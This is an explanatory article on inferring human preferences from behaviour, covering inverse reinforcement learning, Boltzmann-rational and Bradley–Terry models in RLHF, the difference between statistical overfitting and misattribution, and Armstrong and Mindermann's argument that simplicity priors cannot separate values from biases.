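# Overfitting in Learned Models of Human Preferences, and Competing Cognitive Models as a Safeguard

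## What does it mean to learn preferences from behaviour, and what is overfitting here?

Preference learning is the part of machine learning that tries to infer people's preferences from their behaviour. The evidence can be almost any record of human choice, from a driver's steering to a rater's judgement of which of two chatbot answers is better. The result is a reward function, which represents numerically how much a person values each outcome or action. Engineers would like to learn reward functions because writing them by hand tends to go badly. *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) gives the example of training a language model to be polite at all times, where it is extremely hard to write a score that the model cannot raise in some unintended way.

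Nobody observes a reward function directly, so a learning system has to infer what people want from what they choose. To do that, it needs an assumption about how wants lead to actions. If the assumption is wrong, or so loose that almost any wants could have produced the behaviour, the system can fit a person's behaviour and even predict what they will do next while attributing to them preferences they don't have. One suggested safeguard is to consider several rival assumptions at once.

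### Reinforcement learning in reverse

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) does the reverse. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed it as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Steinhardt and Evans, in a post on the pitfalls of IRL, use driving as an example. The states are the positions and directions the car could have, the actions are the control signals, and a transition function gives the probability of each next state after each action. The data are pairs of states and actions from a human driver. Only the reward function that the driver is trying to satisfy is unknown.

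Usually several reward functions would explain the same record. Ramachandran and Amir made this point in 2007 with a world of four states. An agent keeps returning to one state, and from there its preferred action leads at random either back to the same state or on to one of two others. Perhaps the agent values the first state. Perhaps it values one of the other two and uses the first as a way in. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore gave up on finding a single answer and computed a probability for every candidate reward function R, using Bayes' rule:

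P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R, cognitive model) × P(R)

The last term is the prior, the probability of R before anyone has seen the person act. The middle term is the likelihood, the probability of the observed behaviour if R were true. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so after multiplying the two terms, we rescale the results to make the probabilities add up to one. This gives the posterior, the probability of R given the behaviour.

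The likelihood is the difficult part. Suppose an office worker buys lunch at a canteen that sells soup and salad, and soup is worth 1 unit more to her than salad. This reward function alone doesn't determine how likely she is to buy salad today. If she always takes what she values most, the probability is zero. If she chooses at random, it is one half. If she thinks the soup has run out, it is close to one. The probability depends on the cognitive model, a rule for how a person's preferences, beliefs and mental limits produce behaviour (also known as a planner, a behavioural model or a human model). Skalse and Abate treat it as a function from reward functions to policies, where a policy is a rule for how to act in each state. The likelihood in Bayes' rule can't be calculated without this function.

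Some of these assumptions are claims about how the expert's mind works, though they are easy to mistake for technical conveniences. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the expert tries to maximise total reward, which isn't true of someone exploring a new city. They also assume that the expert's policy stays fixed, which lets them multiply the probabilities of the separate actions as if they were independent. Someone who learns from yesterday's wrong turn violates this assumption.

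### Boltzmann rationality

The usual cognitive model is Boltzmann rationality, also called noisy rationality, on which a person picks an option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes it as the most popular stochastic model in reward inference. For options with values v₁, v₂ and so on,

P(person picks option i) = exp(β·vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β·vⱼ)

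The number β (written α in some papers) is the rationality coefficient, which sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 every option is equally probable, and as β grows the probability concentrates on the best one. With two options whose values differ by 1, the probability of choosing the better one simplifies to 1 / (1 + exp(−β)). At β = 1 this is 0.73, so the worker who values soup 1 unit more buys it on about 73 days in 100. At β = 3 it is 0.95.

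Running the same arithmetic backwards, from choice to preference, shows how much β matters to the inference. If soup being worth 1 more to her and salad being worth 1 more are the only two possibilities, and they start out equally probable, then after she buys soup once, the odds that she prefers soup are about 2.7 to 1 at β = 1 and about 20 to 1 at β = 3. The only difference between the two calculations is how careful she is assumed to be. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types* (Ghosal et al., 2022) found that setting β too high is particularly harmful to reward inference, which is roughly what one would expect if a high β makes a person's slips count as strong evidence.

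Choices alone don't reveal the right β either. In the formula, β always multiplies a value, so a value difference of 3 at β = 1 gives the same 95% choice probability as a difference of 1 at β = 3. A careful person with mild preferences can therefore make the same choices as a careless person with strong ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that estimating β requires a calibration reward function, meaning a task for which the person's rewards are already known.

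For decisions that unfold over many steps, the value in the formula is usually the total reward the person can expect after taking an action, if they act optimally from then on. This is a fairly odd picture of a person, who works out the consequences of every action correctly and then slips at random when acting. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that the Boltzmann formula also describes a "satisficing" agent, one who on average settles for something within a fixed margin of the best, if we assume as little as possible about the agent beyond that. A wider margin corresponds to a lower β.

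Jeon and colleagues also show that the formula applies to a wide range of behaviour. A demonstration is a choice among all the paths the person could have taken. Switching a robot off is a choice between stopping it and letting it carry on, so it is evidence that the person prefers the future in which the robot stops. But they point out that in cases like the demonstration, nobody observes the set of options. The designer has to guess what the person was choosing from. This guess is also part of the cognitive model, and a bad one can make the inference wrong.

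When there are exactly two options and β is 1, the Boltzmann model becomes the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(v_A) / (exp(v_A) + exp(v_B))

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented the Bradley–Terry model in 1952 as a way to get scores from pairwise comparisons, and chess ratings use the same equation on a different scale. The model matters here because of its use in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of outputs from an AI system, developers fit a reward function to those comparisons, and the system then trains against that reward function. Developers who use the Bradley–Terry model to fit the reward function have adopted a simple cognitive model of their raters, whether or not they think of it that way. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, observe that such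 models typically make a person's preferences depend on the reward function or on the values of optimal actions, and they propose adding what the rater believes the AI system is capable of.

### Overfitting in the statistical sense

Suppose the canteen has records of fifty of the worker's lunches, and she buys soup on 73% of days regardless of the date or the weather. A developer sets aside ten lunches at random and fits a model to the other forty. The simplest model has one number, the difference in value between soup and salad. A more complex model has a separate number for each combination of weekday and weather. With five weekdays and four kinds of weather, it has twenty numbers, so if the forty lunches are spread evenly, each number is estimated from two lunches.

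In about twelve of the twenty combinations, both lunches will be the same by luck. The model fits those combinations best by predicting that she will always make the same choice. If she bought salad on both rainy Tuesdays, for example, it predicts that she never buys soup on a rainy Tuesday. It fits the forty lunches much better than the simple model does, but it does badly on the ten lunches that the developer kept back. On average, about two of those ten will be purchases that the model rated impossible. This is statistical overfitting, which means fitting accidents of the training data so that predictions get worse on new data from the same source. The developer kept back the ten lunches, called held-out data, to expose this kind of error.

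The standard remedy is regularisation, which means any constraint or penalty that steers learning away from some explanations that fit the data. The developer could drop the twenty numbers altogether, or keep them and penalise each departure from the worker's overall average, so that two salads no longer justify a special rule for rainy Tuesdays but thirty might. Held-out data can help the developer choose the size of the penalty.

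In IRL, the prior P(R) can also help prevent overfitting. Ramachandran and Amir let rewards depend only on the state, not on the action taken in it, partly to avoid overfitting. They also suggest matching the prior to the problem. Where most states probably have negligible reward, they recommend a Gaussian or Laplacian prior, both of which make large rewards improbable. The logarithm of a Laplacian prior falls in proportion to the absolute size of the reward, so finding the most probable R under that prior means maximizing fit minus a penalty for every unit of reward. They prove that Ng and Russell's original algorithm is equivalent to this search when the expert's policy is optimal and fully known.

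Their experiments used simulated agents in randomly generated worlds of 10 to 1,000 states. With a uniform prior, their method recovered rewards closer to the true ones than Ng and Russell's method did. The experimenters could measure this because they had written the true reward function themselves. Tests on human data have no such function to compare with, so they usually check how well a model predicts people's choices.

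### Misattribution

Now suppose that the worker likes salad well enough, but she is allergic to nuts and wrongly believes the canteen's salad contains them, so she buys soup every day. A Boltzmann model that doesn't represent beliefs will attribute this to a strong dislike of salad, and it will predict all ten held-out lunches correctly. Even ten thousand held-out lunches wouldn't reveal the error, because they would come from the same canteen and the same mistaken worker. It would show only if something changed, for example if the canteen put up a "no nuts" sign.

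Misattribution means explaining behaviour by the wrong mix of preferences, beliefs and biases. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) warns of it using the example of a daily smoker who wishes to quit. A model that predicts this person's behaviour well might still miss what they value.

Misattribution can result from misspecification, where the true process lies outside the set of models being considered. Steinhardt, in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, distinguishes this from overfitting with the example of a straight line fitted to a curve. There are more than enough points to fix the line, and noise isn't the problem, but points from a different stretch of the curve would have given a very different line. In Steinhardt's account, overfitting happens when data are scarce and noise drives the estimate, while misspecification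 error can persist however much data there is. A system could also have the right cognitive model and still settle on the wrong rewards, because, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch recall in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, even perfect information about optimal behaviour doesn't single out one reward function.

Writers on preference learning use the word "overfitting" for both problems. Ramachandran and Amir mean the statistical one. A commenter on Steinhardt's post objects that one of his examples, the correlation between margarine consumption and the divorce rate, is "basic overfitting" with no separate mechanism. The commenter seems to be right about that example, since a coincidental correlation should disappear in fresh data, but the objection doesn't apply to the line and the curve. Rohin Shah's introduction to Stuart Armstrong's post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*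 also uses statistical terms for the other problem. It restates the post's argument about inferring biases and rewards together as the claim that regularisation would not work.

Using the same word for both problems is understandable, because in both cases the data leave the model too much freedom. But more lunches of the same kind will fix the rainy-Tuesday rule and not the mistake about the nuts. From here on, "overfitting" on its own means the statistical problem, and the other is still called misattribution.

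### Several cognitive models at once

A learning system that relies on a single cognitive model can be misled by it, so the safeguard studied here is to use several. Evans and colleagues do this with Bayesian inference. Their system starts with a range of possible agents that differ in what they value, what they believe, how noisily they choose, and whether they give too much weight to immediate rewards. It then uses the person's actions to assign a probability to each combination of these traits. When the actions are ambiguous, the probability stays spread over several explanations.

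In one model, the canteen worker is well informed and dislikes salad, while in another she likes salad but is mistaken about nuts. Both predict that she will choose soup tomorrow, so a system can safely order more soup. They disagree about whether she would welcome a nut-free salad, so on that question the system should hold back or ask her. Competing models can explain even a simple choice between A and B. *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions* contrasts people who judge a stretch of behaviour by its total reward with people who judge it by how far it departs from the best decisions.

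Competing cognitive models are a strange defence against overfitting, because adding explanations normally makes it worse. A system that searched through a hundred cognitive models and kept the best-fitting one would have more ways to overfit than a system with only one model. Any protection has to come from keeping the competing models and weighting each by how well it accounts for the behaviour across all its possible parameter settings. The protection also depends on which models are included. If they all assume that the worker knows what is in the salad, they may all imply that she dislikes it.

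## Why can a model predict a person well and still get their preferences wrong?

A model that explains the canteen worker's choice of soup by a dislike of salad will pass any test made up of more of her lunches. In 2017 Steinhardt and Evans argued that this is a general weakness of inverse reinforcement learning. Developers train the system to predict actions and can check its predictions against recorded actions, but they have no record of the reward function. Training therefore corrects an error about what the person wants only if the error also makes a prediction wrong.

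*Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) distinguishes forward models, which predict what people will do given their preferences, from inverse models, which infer needs and desires from behaviour. Forward models are much easier to grade. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) warn that attention to how well an algorithm predicts behaviour can distract from what its developers wanted to learn. In their example, a recommender system predicts clicks, but its developers hope to learn what users prefer, and people sometimes click mindlessly. An algorithm trained on a radiologist's diagnoses predicts what she would say in the moment, including when she is tired, although its developers hope for her considered judgement.

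### Actions, information and plans

Steinhardt and Evans describe three things about a person that a cognitive model can easily get wrong: the actions open to them, the information they have, and their long-term plans.

If a model includes an option that the person didn't really have, the person will seem to have turned it down. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper in front of two packs of peanuts. One is cheap and dull-looking, with extra peanuts, and the other is expensive and flashy. The shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that assumes she compared the two will infer that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

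Freedman and colleagues tested mistakes of this kind on simulated people in small grid worlds. The median loss in performance was zero for each of the five kinds of mismatch they tried, because the robot's beliefs usually didn't shift enough to change what it did. But some cases went very badly. In one, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal square, so the best she could demonstrate was a long route through lava. The robot assumed she had considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava, so it inferred badly wrong rewards. In the most extreme mismatches, the robot's beliefs ended up roughly the opposite of the truth.

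Steinhardt and Evans describe how wrong assumptions about what a person knows can lead a model to infer the wrong preferences. In one example, someone travels to a café that has already closed. If the model assumes that people know everything relevant, it rules out the possibility that the person wanted a drink and treats the trip as evidence of some other preference, such as a fondness for walks. In another example, someone takes a drug that is widely known to be ineffective. The person may wrongly believe that it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects, and each explanation implies different preferences.

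Plans are hard to infer partly because the data usually leave out their outcomes. An online service might record a student reading course notes every evening, but probably not the exam she passes or the internship she gets as a result. Without those, the reading looks like something she does for its own sake. Much of the data also covers many people, each only briefly, so it is hard to tell whether two people doing different things on the same day have different plans or are at different stages of the same one.

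### Ninety-nine dull days

Even a complete record may favour the wrong explanation. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a person who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. Suppose a developer compares two models of her. In the "dull-work model", she enjoys boring tasks. This model predicts another boring day every day and is right 99% of the time. In the "goal model", she is working towards the goal on day 100. If this model also correctly describes how the work leads to the goal, it is right 100% of the time.

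But the goal model needs many more details to be right, such as how much work the goal takes and when she can take a day off without falling behind. If small mistakes about these details reduce its accuracy to 98.5%, a developer who keeps the more accurate model will keep the one with the wrong preference. Longer plans leave the goal model even less room for error. If the goal comes on day 1,000, the goal model will be less accurate than its rival if it is wrong on more than one of those days.

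Small mistakes are hard to avoid because practical systems approximate the Bayesian calculation. *MindZero* (2026), which infers people's beliefs and goals from their behaviour as they act, notes that the exact calculation can be intractable in real settings. There are infinitely many combinations of beliefs and goals, and the system has to work out what a person would do under each one.

Steinhardt and Evans themselves raise the objection that counting correct days is too crude. The way the person goes about her boring task might lead towards a goal in a manner that would be unlikely if she did it for pleasure. They suggest that the true model might then win on log score, which is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that a model gave to what actually happened. Higher is better, and 0 is perfect.

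Changing the score isn't enough to put the goal model ahead. If each model's confidence exactly matches its accuracy, the dull-work model scores about −5.6 over the 100 days (using natural logarithms) and the goal model about −7.8. But adding detail to the data can reverse the order. Suppose the boring task is study, and the record also shows which chapter the person reads each day. If the goal model gives the chapter she reads a probability of 0.205 and the dull-work model gives it 0.2, that small difference adds up over 99 days and puts the goal model ahead.

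So the objection has some force, and some evidence supports it. *Knowing me, knowing you*, a review of attempts to give AI systems a "theory of mind" (the ability to infer what others believe and want), cites surveys of self-driving research that found that models mapping observations straight to actions are insufficient. But this only suggests that representing mental states helps prediction. A model could represent the wrong mental states and still get much of the benefit.

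Steinhardt and Evans reply with an example from language modelling. The most successful models they knew of treated language as a sequence in which each word depends on the words before it, even though linguistic theory says that sentences have a tree structure, with phrases nested inside phrases. They suggest that the trees matter for prediction only in uncommon cases, such as long-range or nested dependencies, so getting those cases right barely improves the prediction score. A person's goals might likewise make a difference on only a few days in a hundred. Today's large language models don't have parse trees built in either, although they may well learn something similar. The example shows that a truer model can predict worse than a less true one, but not how often it will. That depends on how much of the recorded detail reflects the person's goal, and on whether the goal model gets that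 detail right.

In some cases, extra data of the same kind can't help. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an assistant that watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. The reward of a situation is what she gets from being in it, while its value also includes the future rewards it leads to. For Alice, vegetables might have low reward but high value.

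Marklund and colleagues then consider a common method that learns rewards from comparisons between short stretches of behaviour. Suppose each comparison is between a single step to situation A and a single step to situation B, from the same starting point. Writing σ(x) for 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), the Bradley–Terry curve, the method assumes

P(A preferred to B) = σ(reward of A − reward of B)

whereas people who look ahead choose according to

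P(A preferred to B) = σ(value of A − value of B)

The system's formula gives exactly the right probabilities if it uses each situation's value in place of its reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that the method learns these values, up to a constant, when it has unlimited comparisons connecting all the situations. It then predicts people's comparisons as well as any model could, but treats everything Alice does for her health as something she enjoys. The proof assumes a model of how people choose and isn't based on human data, though looking ahead is fairly common.

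### Biases as free parameters

An obvious remedy is to use a more realistic cognitive model. In *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023), Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues call for algorithm designers to draw on psychology, because algorithms that learn from behaviour fail to reflect people's preferences when biases affect their decisions. Charlie Steiner, an AI alignment researcher, has described a dilemma that this remedy creates.

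A model that assumes people are perfectly rational can't treat any of their choices as mistakes. When people buy lottery tickets or drive without seatbelts, the model must treat these as things they value. Steiner adds that if people aren't taking the best action to ensure humanity's survival, the model implies that survival can't matter to them very much.

But allowing for mistakes makes it harder to tell what people value. Suppose fastening a seatbelt is 1 unit of bother for a driver, and the belt prevents a serious injury on one trip in a million. A perfectly rational driver would leave it off only if the injury mattered to her less than a million units. If she perceives only a hundredth of the risk, the limit rises to 100 million. If the model leaves the fraction open, there is no limit, and leaving the belt off is consistent with any degree of concern for her own safety. Allowing for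 laziness or susceptibility to advertising would give the model more freedom of this kind. Stuart Armstrong showed the extreme case, in which any values can fit a person's behaviour.

Steiner adds that when a model includes even fairly mild biases, the learning system may no longer be guaranteed to eventually describe people correctly, even if they really do work as the model says. Leaving biases out can also lead to mistakes. Steinhardt and Evans simulated a procrastinator, and a model that didn't account for procrastination inferred that she didn't care about her task.

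Steiner compares the problem to a neural network with far more parameters than it needs. Such a network could easily overfit, but in practice large networks often generalise very well, especially if developers regularise them or stop training when performance on held-out data peaks. A large network with regularisation can do better than any smaller network without it. This suggests that we might learn preferences by starting with a rich, flexible model of people and regularising it.

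The analogy fails because accurate prediction is enough for an image classifier but not for a model of preferences. If two networks have different parameters but always agree on which photos contain a cat, the developer can use either. Two models of the driver might also make the same predictions for every trip, even though in one she hardly minds being injured and in the other she underestimates the risk. It matters a lot which model is right, because only the second implies that she would welcome a warning.

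Standard regularisation may not select the right model. One common method penalises the sum of the squared parameters, and another, dropout, switches off random parts of the network during training. Neither has any obvious connection to what the driver wants. A penalty on large rewards could even favour the wrong model, in which the driver hardly minds being injured.

Steiner doubts that such methods are enough, though he bases this on argument rather than an experiment. He wants the system to model people the way people model each other, as having beliefs and desires. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance. A penalty that favoured such explanations would be much more complicated than the usual ones. Developers might have to learn it from data, and would then need a way to make sure they had learned the right one. Steiner still thinks regularisation is worth trying,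 since the intentional stance might turn out to be the "obvious" way to model humans.

He also considers using a text predictor to find out what humans value. OpenAI trained GPT-2, a language model it released in 2019, only to predict the next word, but the model could also answer factual questions. Perhaps a system could likewise learn about human values as a by-product, and developers could identify those values by examining its answers.

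Later tests give some reason for caution, because knowing about minds and predicting behaviour don't always go together in language models. *SimpleToM* (2024) asked models about characters in short stories. The larger ones, including GPT-5 in the published results, were much better at saying what a character was aware of than at predicting what the character would do, with a gap of at least 30%. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026) tested whether GPT-4o, a model from 2024, made consistent inferences about beliefs and other mental states across two invented settings. Only its inferences about beliefs carried over reliably, with a correlation of 0.78. That isn't encouraging for extracting preferences, though a single model's answers about fictional characters are limited evidence.

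### Using the learned reward in new situations

None of this matters much if the aim is only to copy what people already do. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) points out that in imitation learning, where a system copies an expert's behaviour, the inferred preferences needn't be the expert's real ones. Its analysis also suggests that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. An imitator can often still work well despite such errors, as long as its situation stays the same.

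Now suppose a shortcut to the day-100 goal becomes available. The dull-work model predicts that the person will ignore it and carry on with her boring task, so an assistant that relied on the model might not mention the shortcut. This is also a failure of prediction, but it shows up only after the situation has changed.

An AI system that acts on a learned reward can create new situations, because it searches for whatever scores highest, including actions that no person in the data took. Marklund and colleagues illustrate this with a world of three states. In the first, the agent gets a reward of 0 and has only a small chance of moving on. The second is a chore with a reward of −1, where the agent can stay indefinitely. The third is a goal with a large reward, after which the agent returns to the start.

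Suppose the goal is worth 100 and the chance of moving on is 1 in 100. An agent that always moves on earns about 0.97 per step on average. But suppose the learned reward for the chore is 5, because people rightly see it as a step towards the goal. Under the learned reward, staying at the chore earns 5 per step and moving on earns about 1.03. The agent will therefore do the chore forever and earn a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result.

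Marklund and colleagues point to a similar outcome in a real system. In 2018 Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games using learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. The trained agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

Steinhardt suggests judging inferred preferences by whether they predict behaviour well across many possible situations, rather than only the one in the training data. This would expose the dull-work model if developers could find or create a situation with a short-cut. But Steinhardt and Evans argue that even perfect prediction in every such situation wouldn't be enough. They describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a universally effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the health effects or assumes he would relapse. The theory that Bob values smoking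 predicts his behaviour very well, but a good assistant wouldn't offer him cigarettes at random moments.

Some people would answer that Bob does value smoking, whatever he says about it. Economists have a similar dispute. In *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025) observe that respecting people's choices does little to correct their mistakes, while nudging them towards better choices requires assumptions about what is good for everyone. They propose that algorithms act as "thought partners" and help each person move closer to judgements they would stand by on reflection. Steinhardt and Evans had mentioned a related idea, giving more weight to choices that people make after long thought, expert advice or a trial period. They thought it would be hard to turn this into an algorithm that learns safely. The idea also assumes that the more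 effort someone puts into a decision, the better it tends to fit their values.

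## Can more data or a preference for simple explanations solve the problem?

The usual remedies for a bad statistical model are more data and a preference for simpler explanations. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017, presented at NeurIPS 2018), Armstrong and Mindermann argue that neither is enough to infer what a person wants if we know nothing about how she turns her wants into actions. They prove this for more data. Their case against simplicity combines a proof with an informal argument that is open to doubt.

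### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person using three objects. Her policy π gives the action she takes in every state. Her reward function R gives each action in each state a number between −1 and 1. Her cognitive model p turns a reward function into a policy, so it contains all her reasoning, mistakes and biases. A pair (p, R) is a decomposition of her policy if

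p(R) = π

The learning system has to find the right decomposition, or at least the right R.

Their first theorem is that, for any policy and any reward function, some decomposition of the policy includes that reward function. To prove it, take any reward function R and any policy π, and let p be the cognitive model that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π, so (p, R) is a decomposition of π. For the canteen worker, p is like a timetable. She buys soup because it is on the timetable, and she would do the same whether she loved soup, hated it or didn't care what she had for lunch.

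More data can't help, because the system in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof already has all the data there could be. They assume it has the person's exact policy, including what the person would do in situations that have never come up. For example, the policy specifies that the worker would switch to salad if the canteen put up a "no nuts" sign. This is good evidence that she likes salad and was wrong about the nuts only if signs affect people by changing their beliefs. If we allow every cognitive model, she might hate salad and feel compelled to buy whatever has a sign next to it.

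Other ambiguities in IRL are less serious. Doubling every reward changes neither the best behaviour nor the person's ranking of the options, so the system doesn't need to know the scale. Some ambiguities arise from watching an optimal agent in too few environments, and watching it in enough different ones can resolve them. But the ambiguity that arises when the agent might not be optimal remains in both cases.

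Perhaps the system could examine the person's internal reasoning instead. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand that only an unlikely pair of tens would beat, though Bob has been playing confidently. Alice calls, which is the right move if she wants money and goes by the odds. It is also the right move if she wants to seduce Bob by letting him win and takes his confidence to mean that he has the tens. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand. If Alice were a computer program, we might tell which one she has by checking whether her code estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. But this works only if the variables in the code mean what their names suggest, and the brain has no named variables to check.

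Even knowing an agent's entire program can leave it unclear what the agent wants. Armstrong describes an agent that keeps pressing one button until an outsider presses a control, and then switches to a different button. The control might have overridden the agent's wishes, freed it from an annoying duty, or changed what it enjoys. A commenter objected that for a real human this is a question for biology, since a change that damages someone usually makes them worse at surviving. That's a sensible way to investigate, but it adds an assumption about which changes count as damage.

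### How badly an assistant could do

Suppose an assistant has to act on the person's behalf without knowing R. Its regret is the reward it misses by not following the best policy:

Regret(a, R) = V_R(best policy for R) − V_R(a)

Here a is the assistant's policy, and V_R is the expected total reward under R. Let M be the largest regret any policy could have under any reward function. The theorem is that every policy the assistant could follow has a regret of at least M/2 under some reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann don't repeat the proof. They take the result from Tom Everitt and colleagues, who proved it for agents with a corrupted reward signal.

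To prove this, let R₀ be a reward function under which some policy w has the maximum regret M, and let b be the best policy for R₀. Under R₀, no policy earns more than b or less than w, and b earns M more than w. The assistant's policy must therefore earn at least M/2 less than b or at least M/2 more than w. In the first case, its regret under R₀ is at least M/2. In the second, its regret under −R₀ is at least M/2, because reversing the sign of every reward makes w the best policy. The person's behaviour is compatible with both R₀ and −R₀, so the assistant can't rule out a regret of at least M/2.

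For example, an assistant might order the worker either soup or salad, where one is worth 1 to her and the other −1. If it always orders soup and she wanted salad, its regret is 2, the maximum possible. If it orders soup with probability q, its worst-case regret is the larger of 2q and 2(1 − q), which reaches its minimum of 1 when q is one half. So even an assistant that has watched her eat lunch for years can't achieve a lower worst-case regret than it would by tossing a coin.

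This standard is strict because it takes the worst case over all reward functions, ignoring how plausible they are. If the assistant had good reason to think the soup-lover reward function was a thousand times more probable than the salad-lover one, it could order soup with an expected regret of about 0.002. To justify that judgment, it needs a defensible prior, and the obvious candidate is Occam's razor.

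### Three simple explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the object. A standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit of length. Every decomposition reproduces the policy exactly, so all of them fit the data equally well, and their relative probabilities depend only on the prior.

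Unfortunately, some useless decompositions are very simple. Armstrong and Mindermann give three:

- **The timetable.** The cognitive model ignores its reward function and returns π, and the reward is zero everywhere. The worker wants nothing.
- **The greedy maximiser.** The reward is 1 for whatever action π prescribes and 0 for any other, and the cognitive model picks the action with the highest immediate reward. The worker wants to do exactly what she does, and always succeeds.
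- **The perfect minimiser.** The reward is −1 for the action π prescribes and 0 for any other, and the cognitive model picks the action with the lowest immediate reward. The worker wants to do anything except what she does, and always fails.

An assistant that believed the first would have no reason to do anything for her. If it believed the second, it would preserve her mistake about the nuts, and if it believed the third, it would stop her from doing whatever she had chosen.

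The timetable, the greedy maximiser and the perfect minimiser can each be built from any other decomposition with little extra code. The shortest program that outputs some pair (p, R) for the worker can be extended to produce π by adding an instruction to apply p to R. Adding "ignore the input and return π" and a reward of zero then gives the timetable. Adding "return 1 if the action matches π, otherwise 0" and a loop that finds the largest number gives the greedy maximiser instead. The perfect minimiser needs the same additions as the greedy maximiser, plus two minus signs. These additions are the same length however complicated the worker is. So if the shortest decomposition takes K bits, each of the three takes at most K + c bits, where c is a constant that depends on the programming language.

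This step is a proof if the language can express the additions briefly, but some languages can't. For example, someone could design a language in which the right decomposition is the single symbol "0" and all the others are very long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable but acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

They also prove that a second decomposition produces the same behaviour as the right one but has the opposite preferences, and that the two differ in length by at most c bits. The second decomposition reverses the sign of the reward function, and its cognitive model reverses the sign again before doing anything else.

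Other definitions of simplicity have similar problems. A prior that also penalises running time would still favour the timetable, which runs π only once. The greedy maximiser looks slower because it runs π once for every action it compares, but Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the other two pairs can be fast if the cognitive model can read the reward function's source code and take a shortcut. Penalising only the reward function's length favours the timetable, whose reward is zero, and penalising only the cognitive model's length favours the greedy maximiser. A compromise would penalise complexity in the cognitive model more heavily than in the reward function. The post *Bias in rationality is much worse than noise* objects that people's preferences about things like cooking and music really are complex.

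It is less clear how much this matters for ordinary machine learning. Rohin Shah thinks Armstrong's argument suggests that regularisation would fail too, but he notes that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and doesn't clearly extend to every regularisation technique.

### The step without a proof

The proof shows that the three useless decompositions are nearly as simple as the simplest one, but the right decomposition could still be the simplest. This matters because under a simplicity prior, a few extra bits make a decomposition much less probable. If the right decomposition is the shortest and each useless one needs 50 more bits, then each useless one is about 10¹⁵ times less probable, and Occam's razor would work very well against them.

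Armstrong and Mindermann therefore also conjecture, informally, that the right decomposition is considerably longer than the shortest. By "right" they mean that it agrees with human judgements about what is rational. They don't define this formally, because a formal definition would probably solve the whole problem.

One of their arguments is that human biases are complicated. In an experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The right decomposition has to specify the size of this effect for each product and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. But the policy is complicated in the same way, since it includes what people pay. If a brain produces those payments by combining wants with biases, the shortest program for the policy might do so too, in which case no decomposition would be shorter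 than the right one.

A better argument, from *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, is that preferences and biases together contain more information than behaviour does. The right decomposition has to specify how far each action falls short of what the person really wants. For example, it has to count paying more because of a random number as a mistake, but paying more for nicer chocolate as sensible. The useless decompositions don't need this information, because the timetable and the greedy maximiser imply that the person never makes a mistake, and the perfect minimiser implies that she makes the same-sized mistake at every step.

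Armstrong (2021), in *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information*, illustrates the point with someone bidding for chocolate in an auction where the best strategy is to bid what the chocolate is worth to you. In a simplified version, she bids 5 for milk chocolate labelled "sweet" and 3 for dark chocolate labelled "sour". She might prefer milk chocolate, or she might like both equally and be put off by the word. If we changed the label to "savoury" and she bid 5, we would know that the word matters, but not whether it had misled her or whether she enjoys chocolate more when it has a nice name. Most of us would say it had misled her, partly because we know that "sour" has negative connotations. Armstrong accepts that assumptions like this are true of people, but says that an AI system doesn't acquire them just by observing behaviour.

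The extra information might still be small if a short program could work out a person's biases from her policy. Armstrong and Mindermann give two reasons to doubt this. First, people judge rationality differently. In one study, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another, people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Second, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple theory of rationality without finding one. Armstrong and Mindermann call that failure indicative rather than proof, which seems fair. Physicists haven't found a complete set of laws either, but few conclude that simplicity is a bad guide. Disagreement about difficult gambles also doesn't show that recognising a mistake about nuts takes much information.

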